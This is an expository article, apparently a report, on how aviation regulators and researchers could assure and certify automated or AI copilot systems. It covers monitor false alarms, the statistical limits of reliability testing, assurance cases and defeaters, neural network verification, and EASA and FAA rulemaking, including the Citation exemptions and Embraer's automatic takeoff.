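One answer is to give the monitor a "gear jammed" condition that replaces the usual rule with limits for flying with the gear down. Another is to rank the rules, so that avoiding terrain comes before protecting the gear. The draft ASTM standard requires a clear order of priority when monitors recommend different recoveries, but lets the designer set it. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose between them.

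Neither answer covers a combination of failures that nobody expected. In that case, breaking a rule may be the safest choice, so the monitor should warn of the breach without preventing it. This is a good reason not to let the monitor intervene on every rule.

#### False alarms are dangerous too

In May 1997, the crew of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, which a monitor treated as impossible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The monitor worked as designed, but the automatic reset it triggered blanked the displays when the pilots most needed them.

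Even harmless false alarms can teach pilots to ignore real ones. Alves and colleagues would accept about one per aircraft per year, which they translate into a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 per hour. (For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, that is closer to one every three years.) If the aircraft actually became unsafe once in a million hours, and the monitor caught every case, the share of alarms that were real would be:

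10⁻⁶ ÷ (10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1%

Making the monitor more cautious would catch more dangers but reduce that share further. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence in the monitor and so few false alarms are hard to achieve together.

Littlewood and Rushby reply that the monitor's response should match the harm a false alarm could do. A mistaken warning about fuel distribution takes the pilots a few minutes to check, so modest confidence in the monitor is enough. Resetting the displays during a stall requires far more. They also show how testing can help. If the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a fault that causes false alarms, and tests show that a faulty monitor would raise them no more than once in 1,000 hours, the expected rate is at most one in a million hours, excluding false alarms caused by shared equipment.

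That calculation would not have helped flight 903, because the monitor's rule was wrong. Testing the rule on recordings of ordinary flights might not have exposed the error either, since airliners hardly ever roll that fast. The tests would have needed to include flights that were already in trouble.

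## How much confidence testing, analysis and experience can give

Tests can expose a bad rule or a software fault, but they can't show that a catastrophe is rarer than once in a billion flight hours. Rushby estimates that a maker can test a system for about 100,000 hours, while all the aircraft of one type may fly about a billion hours in total, so confidence about the remaining hours has to come from something other than testing.

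### Why testing alone falls short

Suppose a system runs for 100,000 hours without failing. It might fail once in a million hours on average, or it might fail once in 50,000 and the testers were lucky. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated how much a clean run should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the rate is constant, the chance of surviving another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is:

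*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a system has run for 100,000 hours of testing without failure, and we had no prior opinion about its reliability, it has a 50% chance of running another 100,000 hours without failure. Its chance of running a billion hours without failure is about 1 in 10,000. Raising that chance to 50% would take a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years for one aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can argue about how to represent having no prior opinion, but no reasonable choice closes a gap of several orders of magnitude.

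The target of one failure per billion hours is not absurdly strict. At that rate, a critical system would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, it would take about 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

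Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that show up most often are found and removed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total test time at the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next one, and by the 130th failure it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another program and found that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

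A thousand computers, each running a hundred times faster than real time, could simulate a billion hours in about 14 months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has eased the problem of test length. The tests are then limited by how realistic the test equipment is and whether it can recognise a wrong output. Tests that include a human pilot cannot be sped up in this way.

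### The chance that there are no faults

Engineers therefore need some grounds for confidence before testing starts. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes that the reviews and checks in DO-178C, the software standard, support a probability that the software contains no fault that could cause a failure of the severity in question. They don't measure a failure rate. To put a number on this probability, one could imagine 100 systems that met the same objectives and ask how many would ever fail because of a software fault.

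Let *p* be the probability that the system is fault-free, and *q* its failure rate per hour if it is faulty. The chance of surviving *n* hours is:

P(no failure in *n* hours) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

A fault-free system never fails from a design fault, however long it runs, so the first term does not shrink. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 1 in 100,000:

after 100,000 hours: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37 ≈ 0.94

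after a billion hours: 0.9 + 0.1 × (almost 0) ≈ 0.90

So a 90% chance of having no faults gives at least a 90% chance of no failure over the aircraft type's whole life. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) argue in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that this alone satisfies the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in that time. But if regulators approved ten types on this basis, one would probably have faults, and at the rate above it would almost certainly fail eventually.

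How soon a fault is likely to cause a crash also matters. Few people would accept a 10% chance of a fault that brings down one flight in a hundred. Flight tests are good at ruling out such faults, since a system with one would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 test flights without crashing.

The value of *p* is the weak point. The 2014 paper suggests asking certifiers for their estimates, or counting how many approved systems have never failed, and presents the theory as something to test. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the industry wasn't collecting the evidence it would need, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. So a figure like 0.9 is an expert's opinion. For a trained neural network, which has no written requirements or readable design, the expert has little evidence on which to base even an opinion.

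### Using early service to support later service

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a belief about faults with a record of clean operation. The assessor has to justify only *p*. Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses whichever value gives the worst prediction. After *r* clean hours, the chance of surviving *t* more is at least the smallest value that this expression takes for any *q*:

[*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ⁺ᵗ] ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ʳ]

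The worst *q* is an intermediate value, because a fault that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up already, and one that almost never causes a failure adds little risk. After 100,000 failure-free hours with *p* = 0.9, the worst fault for the next 100,000 hours is one that causes a failure about once in 140,000 hours.

| Further hours | Chance of no failure, from 100,000 clean hours alone | Worst-case chance, if *p* was 0.9 before testing |
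|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 97% |
| 1 million | 9% | 93% |
| 1 billion | 0.01% | 90% |

A new aircraft type can enter service before there is enough evidence for confidence in a billion hours of flight. In an invented example, 20 aircraft fly 1,500 hours each in the first six months, or 30,000 hours in total. After 100,000 test hours without a failure, the chance that none of them has a failure in that period is at least 99%. If none does, there are 130,000 failure-free hours to support the next six months. If 60 aircraft then fly 90,000 hours, the chance that none has a failure is at least 98%. Rushby and colleagues argue that this is the first scientific explanation of why software certification in aviation works. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply the idea to introducing a new system in stages, with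 safe operation at one scale justifying the next.

Passengers on early flights are in effect part of the test. If the software has a dangerous fault, the first evidence may be a crash. Introducing the software gradually limits how many people fly before the fault appears, but someone still has to decide that the risk is acceptable.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **Past and future flying are alike.** This is a problem for a copilot system that gathers its early hours with two pilots on board, because the second pilot may catch its mistakes. Those hours are weak evidence for flights with a lone pilot.
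- **Failures are independent.** Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that even small departures from this can change the result significantly. Bad weather, for instance, may make several failures likely on the same day.
- **Nothing has failed.** A single failure reduces the 2013 bound to zero, unless the assessor can also justify beliefs about how low the failure rate is if the software is faulty.
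- **The software stays the same.** Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long clean run afterwards seems able to dispel that doubt. A system that kept learning in service would never build up a record for one fixed version.

This caution can require much more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will respond correctly the next 46 times it has to act. A conventional Bayesian calculation requires about 4,600 correct responses in a row, and the conservative one requires roughly 39,000 to 47,000, depending on what the assessor can justify beforehand.

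Even an assessor who tries to use operating data conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the records are poor. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that this can happen with monitors for self-driving cars when the log shows that a monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. It can also be hard to tell whether the monitor was right. If a car brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. An airline would face the same difficulty each time a pilot gave way to a copilot system's objection.

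### Where DO-178C stops fitting

DO-178C lists activities and evidence but doesn't state the argument connecting them to safety. This approach has worked for decades with conventional flight software. Alves and colleagues admit that nobody really understands which parts of the practice make aircraft safe, so it is hard to know what can be dropped or replaced for a copilot system.

The first difficulty is missing requirements. Engineers can trace code to a requirement such as "do not extend the flaps above 200 knots", but not to a goal such as "choose the best diversion airport".

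Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, also fails for neural networks, though less obviously. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, so a handful of images could exercise every statement and decision in it. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the answers useless without lowering the coverage. Alves and colleagues conclude that full coverage may reveal little about what the network has learned, even if the hardware and the software library both meet their standards.

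Planning software has readable code, but its running time can be hard to predict. A planner with three options at each of 20 steps has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible plans. Checking them all at a million plans a second would take 58 minutes. A good planner discards most of them early and usually finishes in a moment, but an unlucky choice near the start can lead to a long search, and the tests may never include that case. Designers could set a time limit and keep a simple safe plan ready, but they would then have to assure that plan as well.

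The FAA requires aircraft systems to be deterministic, and designers already accept some inconvenience to meet this requirement. A single adaptive control law could adjust an aircraft's controls for every speed and altitude, but designers instead use as many as 30 separately certified laws, with complex rules for moving smoothly between them.

Software tests can't cover crew interaction. A test can confirm that the system announces "left gear not locked" within two seconds, but not that a tired pilot who is listening to a controller will hear the message, understand it and believe it. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) describes a NASA workshop where participants identified teamwork between people and machines as the largest barrier to writing certification standards for these systems.

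Several participants suggested licensing autonomous systems instead, as examiners license drivers. Pilots are already licensed this way, without a requirements specification or tests of every connection in the brain. An examiner can judge a pilot from a few hours of flying partly because people who can handle one engine failure can usually handle a similar one. A trained network may not generalise in the same way. Any blind spot it has is also present in every copy of the system, whereas a pilot's affects only that pilot's flights.

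### Assurance cases and overarching properties

Alves and colleagues recommend writing down the missing argument as an assurance case. The case starts with a claim about safety and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. In their version, the steps between claims must be logically valid, so that the main claim has to be true if the smaller ones are. The evidence can't be certain, but it must be strong enough to pass a set threshold.

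They also want the case to be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would overturn it. They would relax certification for the "never give up" modes, but even there they insist on a thorough search for problems. If unknown dangers remain, they would rather include an unsupported claim about them, so that reviewers can see the gap, than leave the dangers out of the case.

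In 2018 they expected an FAA effort on "overarching properties" to give makers the freedom to argue this way. The proposal replaces a long list of activities with three properties that a maker has to demonstrate:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the developers defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the finished system behaves as defined in foreseeable operating conditions.
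- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the definition did not call for has no unacceptable effect.

A maker could then support the correctness of a neural network with evidence more informative than structural coverage. Establishing intent would be as hard as before, because someone still has to work out what a good copilot does.

Take one duty, setting the altitude that a controller assigns by radio. The main claim might be that the system sets a wrong altitude no more often than the hazard assessment allows. (This argument and its figures are invented.) Three smaller claims support it:

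1. The system almost always understands the instruction or asks the controller to repeat it. *Evidence:* in tests on 10,000 recorded instructions, it never accepted a wrong altitude.
2. If it does mishear, it reads the wrong altitude back, and the controller nearly always corrects it. *Evidence:* trials that measured how often controllers notice a wrong readback.
3. It sets exactly the altitude it read back, including any correction. *Evidence:* DO-178C tests of the conventional code that does this.

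The first claim is not enough by itself, because 10,000 tests without a failure give only about an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures. The second claim addresses the errors that remain.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes a rebutting defeater, a reason to think a claim is false, from an undercutting one, a reason to doubt the support for it. A test in which the system accepted 10,000 feet instead of 11,000 would be a rebutting defeater for the first claim.

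The second claim has a less obvious weakness, because the trials measured only how controllers respond to readbacks they can hear. Suppose an instruction was for another aircraft with a similar call sign. Both aircraft reply at once, the transmissions block each other, and the controller never hears the wrong readback. The developers could require the system to ask again whenever it detects overlapping calls, then repeat the trials with blocked transmissions. They could also decide that the remaining risk is small and record why they accept it.

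### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

People who build a case that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that supports it. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

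Bloomfield and Rushby respond to this problem in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They agree that good outside reviewers help, but reviewers usually see a case only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They therefore want developers to search for defeaters throughout the work and document each one, as safety engineers log hazards. Developers can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is not safe. In the altitude example, someone would look for ways to make the aircraft climb to the wrong height, and might well think of blocked transmissions.

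As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains, the case is complete only when the developers have either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This makes an awkward objection harder to ignore, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has thought of the objection.

Counting defeaters is a poor way to measure progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that compares the number of resolved defeaters with the total, without defining how much each one should add to confidence. A team could raise the score by listing twenty trivial doubts and answering them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and notes that people can manipulate numerical measures of confidence too. It proposes recording how serious each defeater is and why it was included or dismissed, so that a reviewer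 can check the judgement. This check still requires reviewers with enough time, knowledge and independence to disagree.

*CoDefeater* examines whether large language models can suggest defeaters that analysts have missed. This seems a good use for them, since a poor suggestion wastes only the time it takes to reject it. A language model would be a less independent check on a copilot system built on a similar model.

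### Proving properties of neural networks

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those between the test cases. The standard example in aviation is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which 45 small neural networks replace a large table of instructions. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers, takes five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

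Each of these neurons outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once the neurons at zero are specified, the rest is simple arithmetic that a tool can check exactly. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex, a tool that Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2017, avoids checking most of them by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

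Researchers used Reluplex to prove that most of the networks will not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They also found inputs for which some networks broke other desired properties. Finding such an input is also useful, because developers can retrain the network or add a rule for that case.

Newer tools are faster and can handle much larger networks. Their annual competition, VNN-COMP, has kept the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark and added image classifiers with millions of parameters. The properties checked for image classifiers are usually weaker. A typical property is that no change to a given picture, up to some small limit per pixel, alters the network's answer. Proof of this property rules out the possibility that a barely visible change alters the answer, but only for that picture and near-copies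 of it.

An engineer can write down the ranges of distance and speed, but nobody has a formula for every picture a landing camera might take of a runway in rain, glare or snow. Without one, there is no precise statement to prove, however much computing power is available. The camera-landing research from 2025 and 2026 that uses consistency checks avoids this problem by testing the network's answer during each approach, instead of trying to prove in advance that every answer will be right.

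Even a sound proof applies only to a description of the system. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software proofs in 1993, and it holds for neural networks too. A proof about ACAS Xu assumes that the measured distance to the other aircraft is accurate. It may also assume exact arithmetic, although the aircraft's computer rounds numbers.

A language model acting as a copilot would be even harder to assure, because most of its duties have no precise definition of a wrong answer. For some dangerous actions, such as shutting down an engine, engineers could use run-time assurance and prove only that a small conventional program blocks the action unless the pilot has confirmed it.

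## How European and United States rules treat such systems

A maker with a convincing safety argument would still need more than one approval before an airline could fly with fewer pilots. Regulators decide separately on the equipment, the size of the crew and the airline's operation:

| Approval | What the regulator decides | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equipment** | Whether the aircraft and its systems meet the design standards | Part 25 for airliners | CS-25 for airliners |
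| **Crew size** | How many pilots must be on board and at the controls | The aircraft's certificate, and operating rules that may require more | The same |
| **Operation** | Whether this airline has the procedures, training and supervision to do it safely | The airline's operations specifications | The airline's certificate, with specific approvals for some kinds of flying |

US design rules base an airliner's minimum crew mainly on workload. The manufacturer has to consider flight path control, collision avoidance, navigation, communication, operating the engines and systems, and command decisions. With enough automation, a manufacturer might one day show that one pilot can manage all of this, but US airline rules would still require at least two pilots, and a qualified relief pilot whenever one of them left the controls to rest.

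In Europe, commercial flights need two pilots at the controls in any jet, and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*. A European air-taxi company therefore needs two pilots to fly a Cessna 525, a light jet, though a private owner can fly the same aircraft alone.

Approval of the operation covers what an airline does with the aircraft. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, an ASTM white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues, distinguishes design assurance, which makes equipment safe, from operational safety assurance, which makes procedures, training and decisions safe. A copilot system blurs this distinction. An airline now teaches its pilots how to choose a diversion airport, but if software makes the choice, the manufacturer has written part of the airline's procedures. An airline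 can brief its pilots on a new policy within days, whereas changing the software would involve the manufacturer and perhaps another approval.

Blanks and colleagues think the airline should remain accountable for the automation's decisions and must therefore be able to see how the automation works and configure it. They note that US rules give the authority to break a rule in an emergency only to the pilot in command, not to the airline. If the only pilot at the controls is unconscious, the system flying the aircraft has no such authority. One solution they raise is for regulators to approve certain deviations in advance as part of the airline's procedures, which would work for emergencies that someone has foreseen.

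### The Citation exemptions

A dispute over older Cessna Citation jets shows what can go wrong when a regulator relaxes crew requirements. Some Citation 500 series jets are certified under Part 23, the US design rules for smaller aircraft, and one pilot can fly them if they carry certain extra equipment. Closely related models are certified under Part 25 and need two pilots. From 1984, the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly these too. It reasoned that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and that the exemptions would provide data for future rules.

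In September 2026 the FAA announced that it would end them. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) gives these reasons:

- **Widespread non-compliance.** A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in the wrong kind of device, and improper checks of pilots, some with falsified records. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended.
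- **Accidents.** Over 18 years, Part 25 Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 Citations flown by one pilot.
- **Weak oversight.** The exemptions belonged to training providers, which had no further contact with the pilots they endorsed. A pilot might not know that an exemption had ended.

The FAA also described a crash in May 2025 that killed all six people on board and injured eight on the ground. The pilot had received an improper check six months earlier. The investigation has not yet established the cause.

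The accident figures do not measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups flew with a single pilot. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, not per flight hour, so the difference would disappear if the Part 25 aircraft had each flown twice as many hours as the others. Two industry groups asked the FAA to release its data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). The FAA's decision to rescind the exemption affects roughly 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*).

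FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford acknowledged that the decision looked abrupt but said it rested on years of data (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026). He is open to a new route to single-pilot flying that would involve more training and changes to the aircraft, according to Ryan's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (2026).

None of this tested a machine copilot. The oversight problem would also be smaller at an airline, because the airline would hold the approval and remain responsible for its pilots, a distinction the FAA makes. The FAA's reasoning from 1984 is more relevant. The agency accepted a lack of evidence of harm as grounds for removing a pilot, and it took four decades to conclude that the exemptions no longer met its test of equivalent safety.

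### Embraer's automatic take-off

When an aircraft has what the FAA calls a "novel or unusual design feature" that existing US design rules don't adequately cover, the agency writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2017), for example, covered an automatic reserve of engine power that Textron wanted to count on when calculating a business jet's go-around performance.

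The latest example is Embraer's Enhanced Takeoff System for the E195-E2, a regional airliner with up to 146 seats. It automates rotation, the point during take-off when a pilot normally pulls back on the controls at a calculated speed to raise the nose. *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the system engages when the pilots advance the thrust levers for take-off. It then controls pitch and bank through rotation and the initial climb, while the pilots keep the aircraft straight on the runway. More consistent rotation could let the aircraft carry more passengers, cargo or fuel from short runways.

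Existing rules presume that a pilot flies the take-off, as Daleo (2026) notes in *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*. They allow for differences in technique, such as a pilot who rotates slightly early. A computer has no technique in this sense, but its sensors are imperfect and its parts have tolerances. The special conditions that the FAA proposed in October 2026 therefore ask what happens when those vary:

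- After an engine failure, the take-off distance must not exceed the distance published in the flight manual.
- With both engines running, the system must not lengthen the take-off distance by more than 1%.
- The system must not make the aircraft unsafe to fly, even if the pilots have set the trim incorrectly.

The 1% limit is strict. For a take-off that needs 1,500 metres, it allows 15 metres. An aircraft moving at 70 metres per second covers that distance in about a fifth of a second, so the system can't raise the nose much later than planned.

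Embraer applied to add the system in December 2021, nearly five years before the FAA proposed these conditions. Final conditions would only define what Embraer has to show, without authorising anyone to use the system. *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Brazil certified the system in November 2026, but US and European authorities make their own decisions. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* reported in August that Brazil's regulator was already working with both.

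The FAA could write numerical limits because rotation happens at a known moment and has a measurable result that can be compared with a published distance. Most of a copilot's duties have no such benchmark. For example, there is no published rate at which competent crews choose the wrong diversion airport, so a regulator could not require a machine to stay within 1% of it. Embraer's system also leaves both pilots in the cockpit, and they still decide whether to take off.

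### Europe's proposed rules for AI

EASA uses special conditions too, but it is also writing general rules for AI. Its rulemaking task RMT.0742 responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI in many industries and amends aviation law to take account of them. Under the task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA will first write a general framework, with accepted ways to comply and guidance, and then adapt the rules for each part of aviation.

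EASA published the first proposal on 10 November 2025. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and it has three main subjects:

- **AI assurance** is evidence that the system does its job safely in the conditions it is meant for.
- **Human factors** covers explanations, alerts, training and the ability to override the system. EASA warned in September 2026 that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Boeing's assumptions about pilots on the 737 MAX would have been a good subject for that question.
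- **Ethics** includes fairness and the use of personal data. This matters for a copilot system that watches the pilot's face for signs of illness, since an airline could use the same recordings to discipline the pilot.

EASA's proposal is cautious. The agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Makers would have to train a new version separately, introduce it through a controlled change, and monitor performance in service. The limit on criticality could exclude the automation that a single-pilot airliner needs most, because losing that automation while the pilot is incapacitated could be catastrophic.

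The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and cautioned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. This position is hard to reconcile with EASA's Level 2, where a system can decide and act under a pilot's oversight. In the association's view, even Proxima, EASA's imagined copilot, would have too much authority.

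Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, Ryan reported. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026 according to Unmanned Airspace, would connect the general framework to the rules for aircraft design, airline operations and other areas. Until those rules are in force, a maker would have to agree with EASA on the requirements for a learned copilot system project by project. EASA's concept papers help with this. They are not binding, but EASA has already applied them to certification projects through special conditions.

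### Learning assurance step by step

EASA's main answer to the problem of neural networks is learning assurance. It adapts development assurance to systems whose behaviour comes from data. EASA set out the method in its 2024 concept paper. For a network that finds the corners of a runway in a camera image, the steps would be roughly these:

1. **Define the task and its limits.** The developers specify the runways, distances, light and weather in which the network must work, and how large an error is acceptable.
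2. **Collect and check the data.** The images must represent all those conditions, and someone must verify that the marked corners are correct. The developers divide the images into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. **Plan the training.** They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success, and record these choices so that others can examine them.
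4. **Train and tune the network.** They use the tuning set to compare versions and to check that the network has not merely memorised its training images.
5. **Test the trained network.** They use images it has never seen, and also check how it responds to disturbances such as glare or a dirty lens.
6. **Transfer it to the aircraft's computer.** This may involve compressing the network or rounding its numbers, which can change its answers.
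7. **Test it again.** They test the transferred network on that computer, and then the complete system against its original requirements.

An independent check then confirms that the data and the training met their requirements. The network is tested twice, in steps 5 and 7, because a network that passed on the developers' computers might behave differently on the aircraft.

Training and test sets can overlap even when no image appears in both. Suppose developers have 500 images from each of 1,000 approaches. If they set aside a random fifth of the images for testing, almost every approach will appear in both sets. The network could then do well on the test by recognising approaches it has already seen. Setting aside 200 whole approaches avoids this, and setting aside whole airports would be stricter.

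The test also becomes much smaller. If the network makes no dangerous error in 200 independent approaches, the developers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1.5% per approach:

3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

Learning assurance can therefore make careless training much less likely, but it does not produce the very low failure rates that a critical function needs. A runway camera at least has a clear task, but developers of a system that manages a whole flight might not get past step 1, because nobody has complete requirements for that job.

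### Reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3

The 2024 paper covered only machine learning. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or knowledge. It also explores Level 3 (advanced automation).

The additions of symbolic AI and Level 3 both matter for copilot systems. Symbolic AI includes planners and rule-based assistants, and EASA had noticed in 2024 that some applicants were returning to such methods because of aviation's safety standards. Level 3 would include a system that takes over from an unconscious pilot.

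EASA describes the draft as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. The agency's consolidation phase, which combines this exploratory work with rulemaking, runs until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention large language models, which were treated as a subject of research at the agency's conference in September.

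Approval of the more capable systems may be far off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035, or a Level 3B system, which works without a person, before 2050. These dates are forecasts, not legal barriers, and AI has advanced quickly enough to make any such forecast doubtful. But faster progress does not by itself produce the evidence a regulator needs.

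### The European task on reduced crews

Approving an AI system under RMT.0742 would not change the number of pilots. A separate task, RMT.0739, covers that and aims to create rules for eMCO, in which one pilot is at the controls during cruise. Its terms of reference require these flights to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot flights.

EASA would set separate requirements for the aircraft, the pilots and the airline. Only an aircraft certified as suitable for eMCO could be used, and EASA planned a special condition for such aircraft in early 2024. Pilots would need additional qualifications, a minimum amount of experience, and mental health screening and support. The airline would need a more capable control centre on the ground, a programme to manage fatigue, and plans for pilot incapacitation. EASA would also consider requiring a specific approval for each airline.

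EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0739 was to use the results of the agency's study of reduced crews, but the study could not show that reduced-crew operations are as safe as operations in current cockpits. The task therefore lacks the evidence its terms require. The terms set no date for a proposal, and the two-pilot rule they describe would remain until EU law changed.

### The FAA's roadmap and the shared standard

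The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan, not a draft rule. It proposes introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and using existing aviation rules and industry standards where possible. It separates *learned* systems, which stay fixed after training, from *learning* systems, which change in service. A learned system can go through approval as one version, but a learning system may soon differ from the version the FAA examined.

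The roadmap also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, because this obscures who is responsible for it. This is sensible for a copilot system, since nobody can hold the machine responsible.

Since then, the FAA and EASA have agreed to align their approval routes for advanced technologies and speed up the integration of automated flight deck technologies. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they reached the agreement at their annual safety conference in June 2026. Their leaders will review progress regularly, and the next conference is in June 2027. The agreement could save a manufacturer from proving the same thing twice in different ways. It does not set technical requirements or reduce the number of pilots.

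Both regulators need a detailed industry standard for machine learning, comparable to DO-178C for conventional software. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing one, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In 2024 EASA said the group's work was still under way and planned to use its progress to complete the expected ways of complying with EASA's own guidance. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work does not list a finished standard. After publication, each regulator would still have to recognise the standard before makers could rely on it for approval.

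### How the rules cover a copilot's duties

A means of compliance is a method that a regulator accepts for showing that a design meets a rule. Parts of each copilot duty already have one:

| Duty | Accepted means of compliance | Only draft or project-specific guidance | No accepted means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Integration** | Programmed functions with complete written requirements, such as following a route | Learned functions that advise a pilot | Combining systems, procedures and outside information into decisions about a whole flight |
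| **Situation assessment** | Limits on position error in satellite receivers; warnings for specified conditions | Learned perception within defined conditions | One assessment of the whole aircraft that also covers conditions nobody listed |
| **Task sharing** | Controls, displays and alerts for human pilots; crew training | Explanations, overrides and changing divisions of work between a pilot and AI | Replacing a second pilot's cross-checks |
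| **Continued control** | Automatic landing in fog; emergency landing on some small aircraft | Automation that works without a pilot's oversight | Flying on after failures beyond those the maker planned for |

The middle column depends heavily on EASA guidance, much of which is written for systems overseen by a capable pilot. A maker could use that guidance to support an assistant on a two-pilot aircraft, but the same evidence would not cover the moment when the only pilot at the controls stops responding.

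Using conventional software would avoid the problems specific to learned systems but would not fill the last column. DO-178C would cover the code, but not whether the requirements include everything a second pilot does for safety. EASA's definition of AI is also broad enough to include rule-based reasoning, so European AI rules could eventually apply to a system that the FAA approves as ordinary software.
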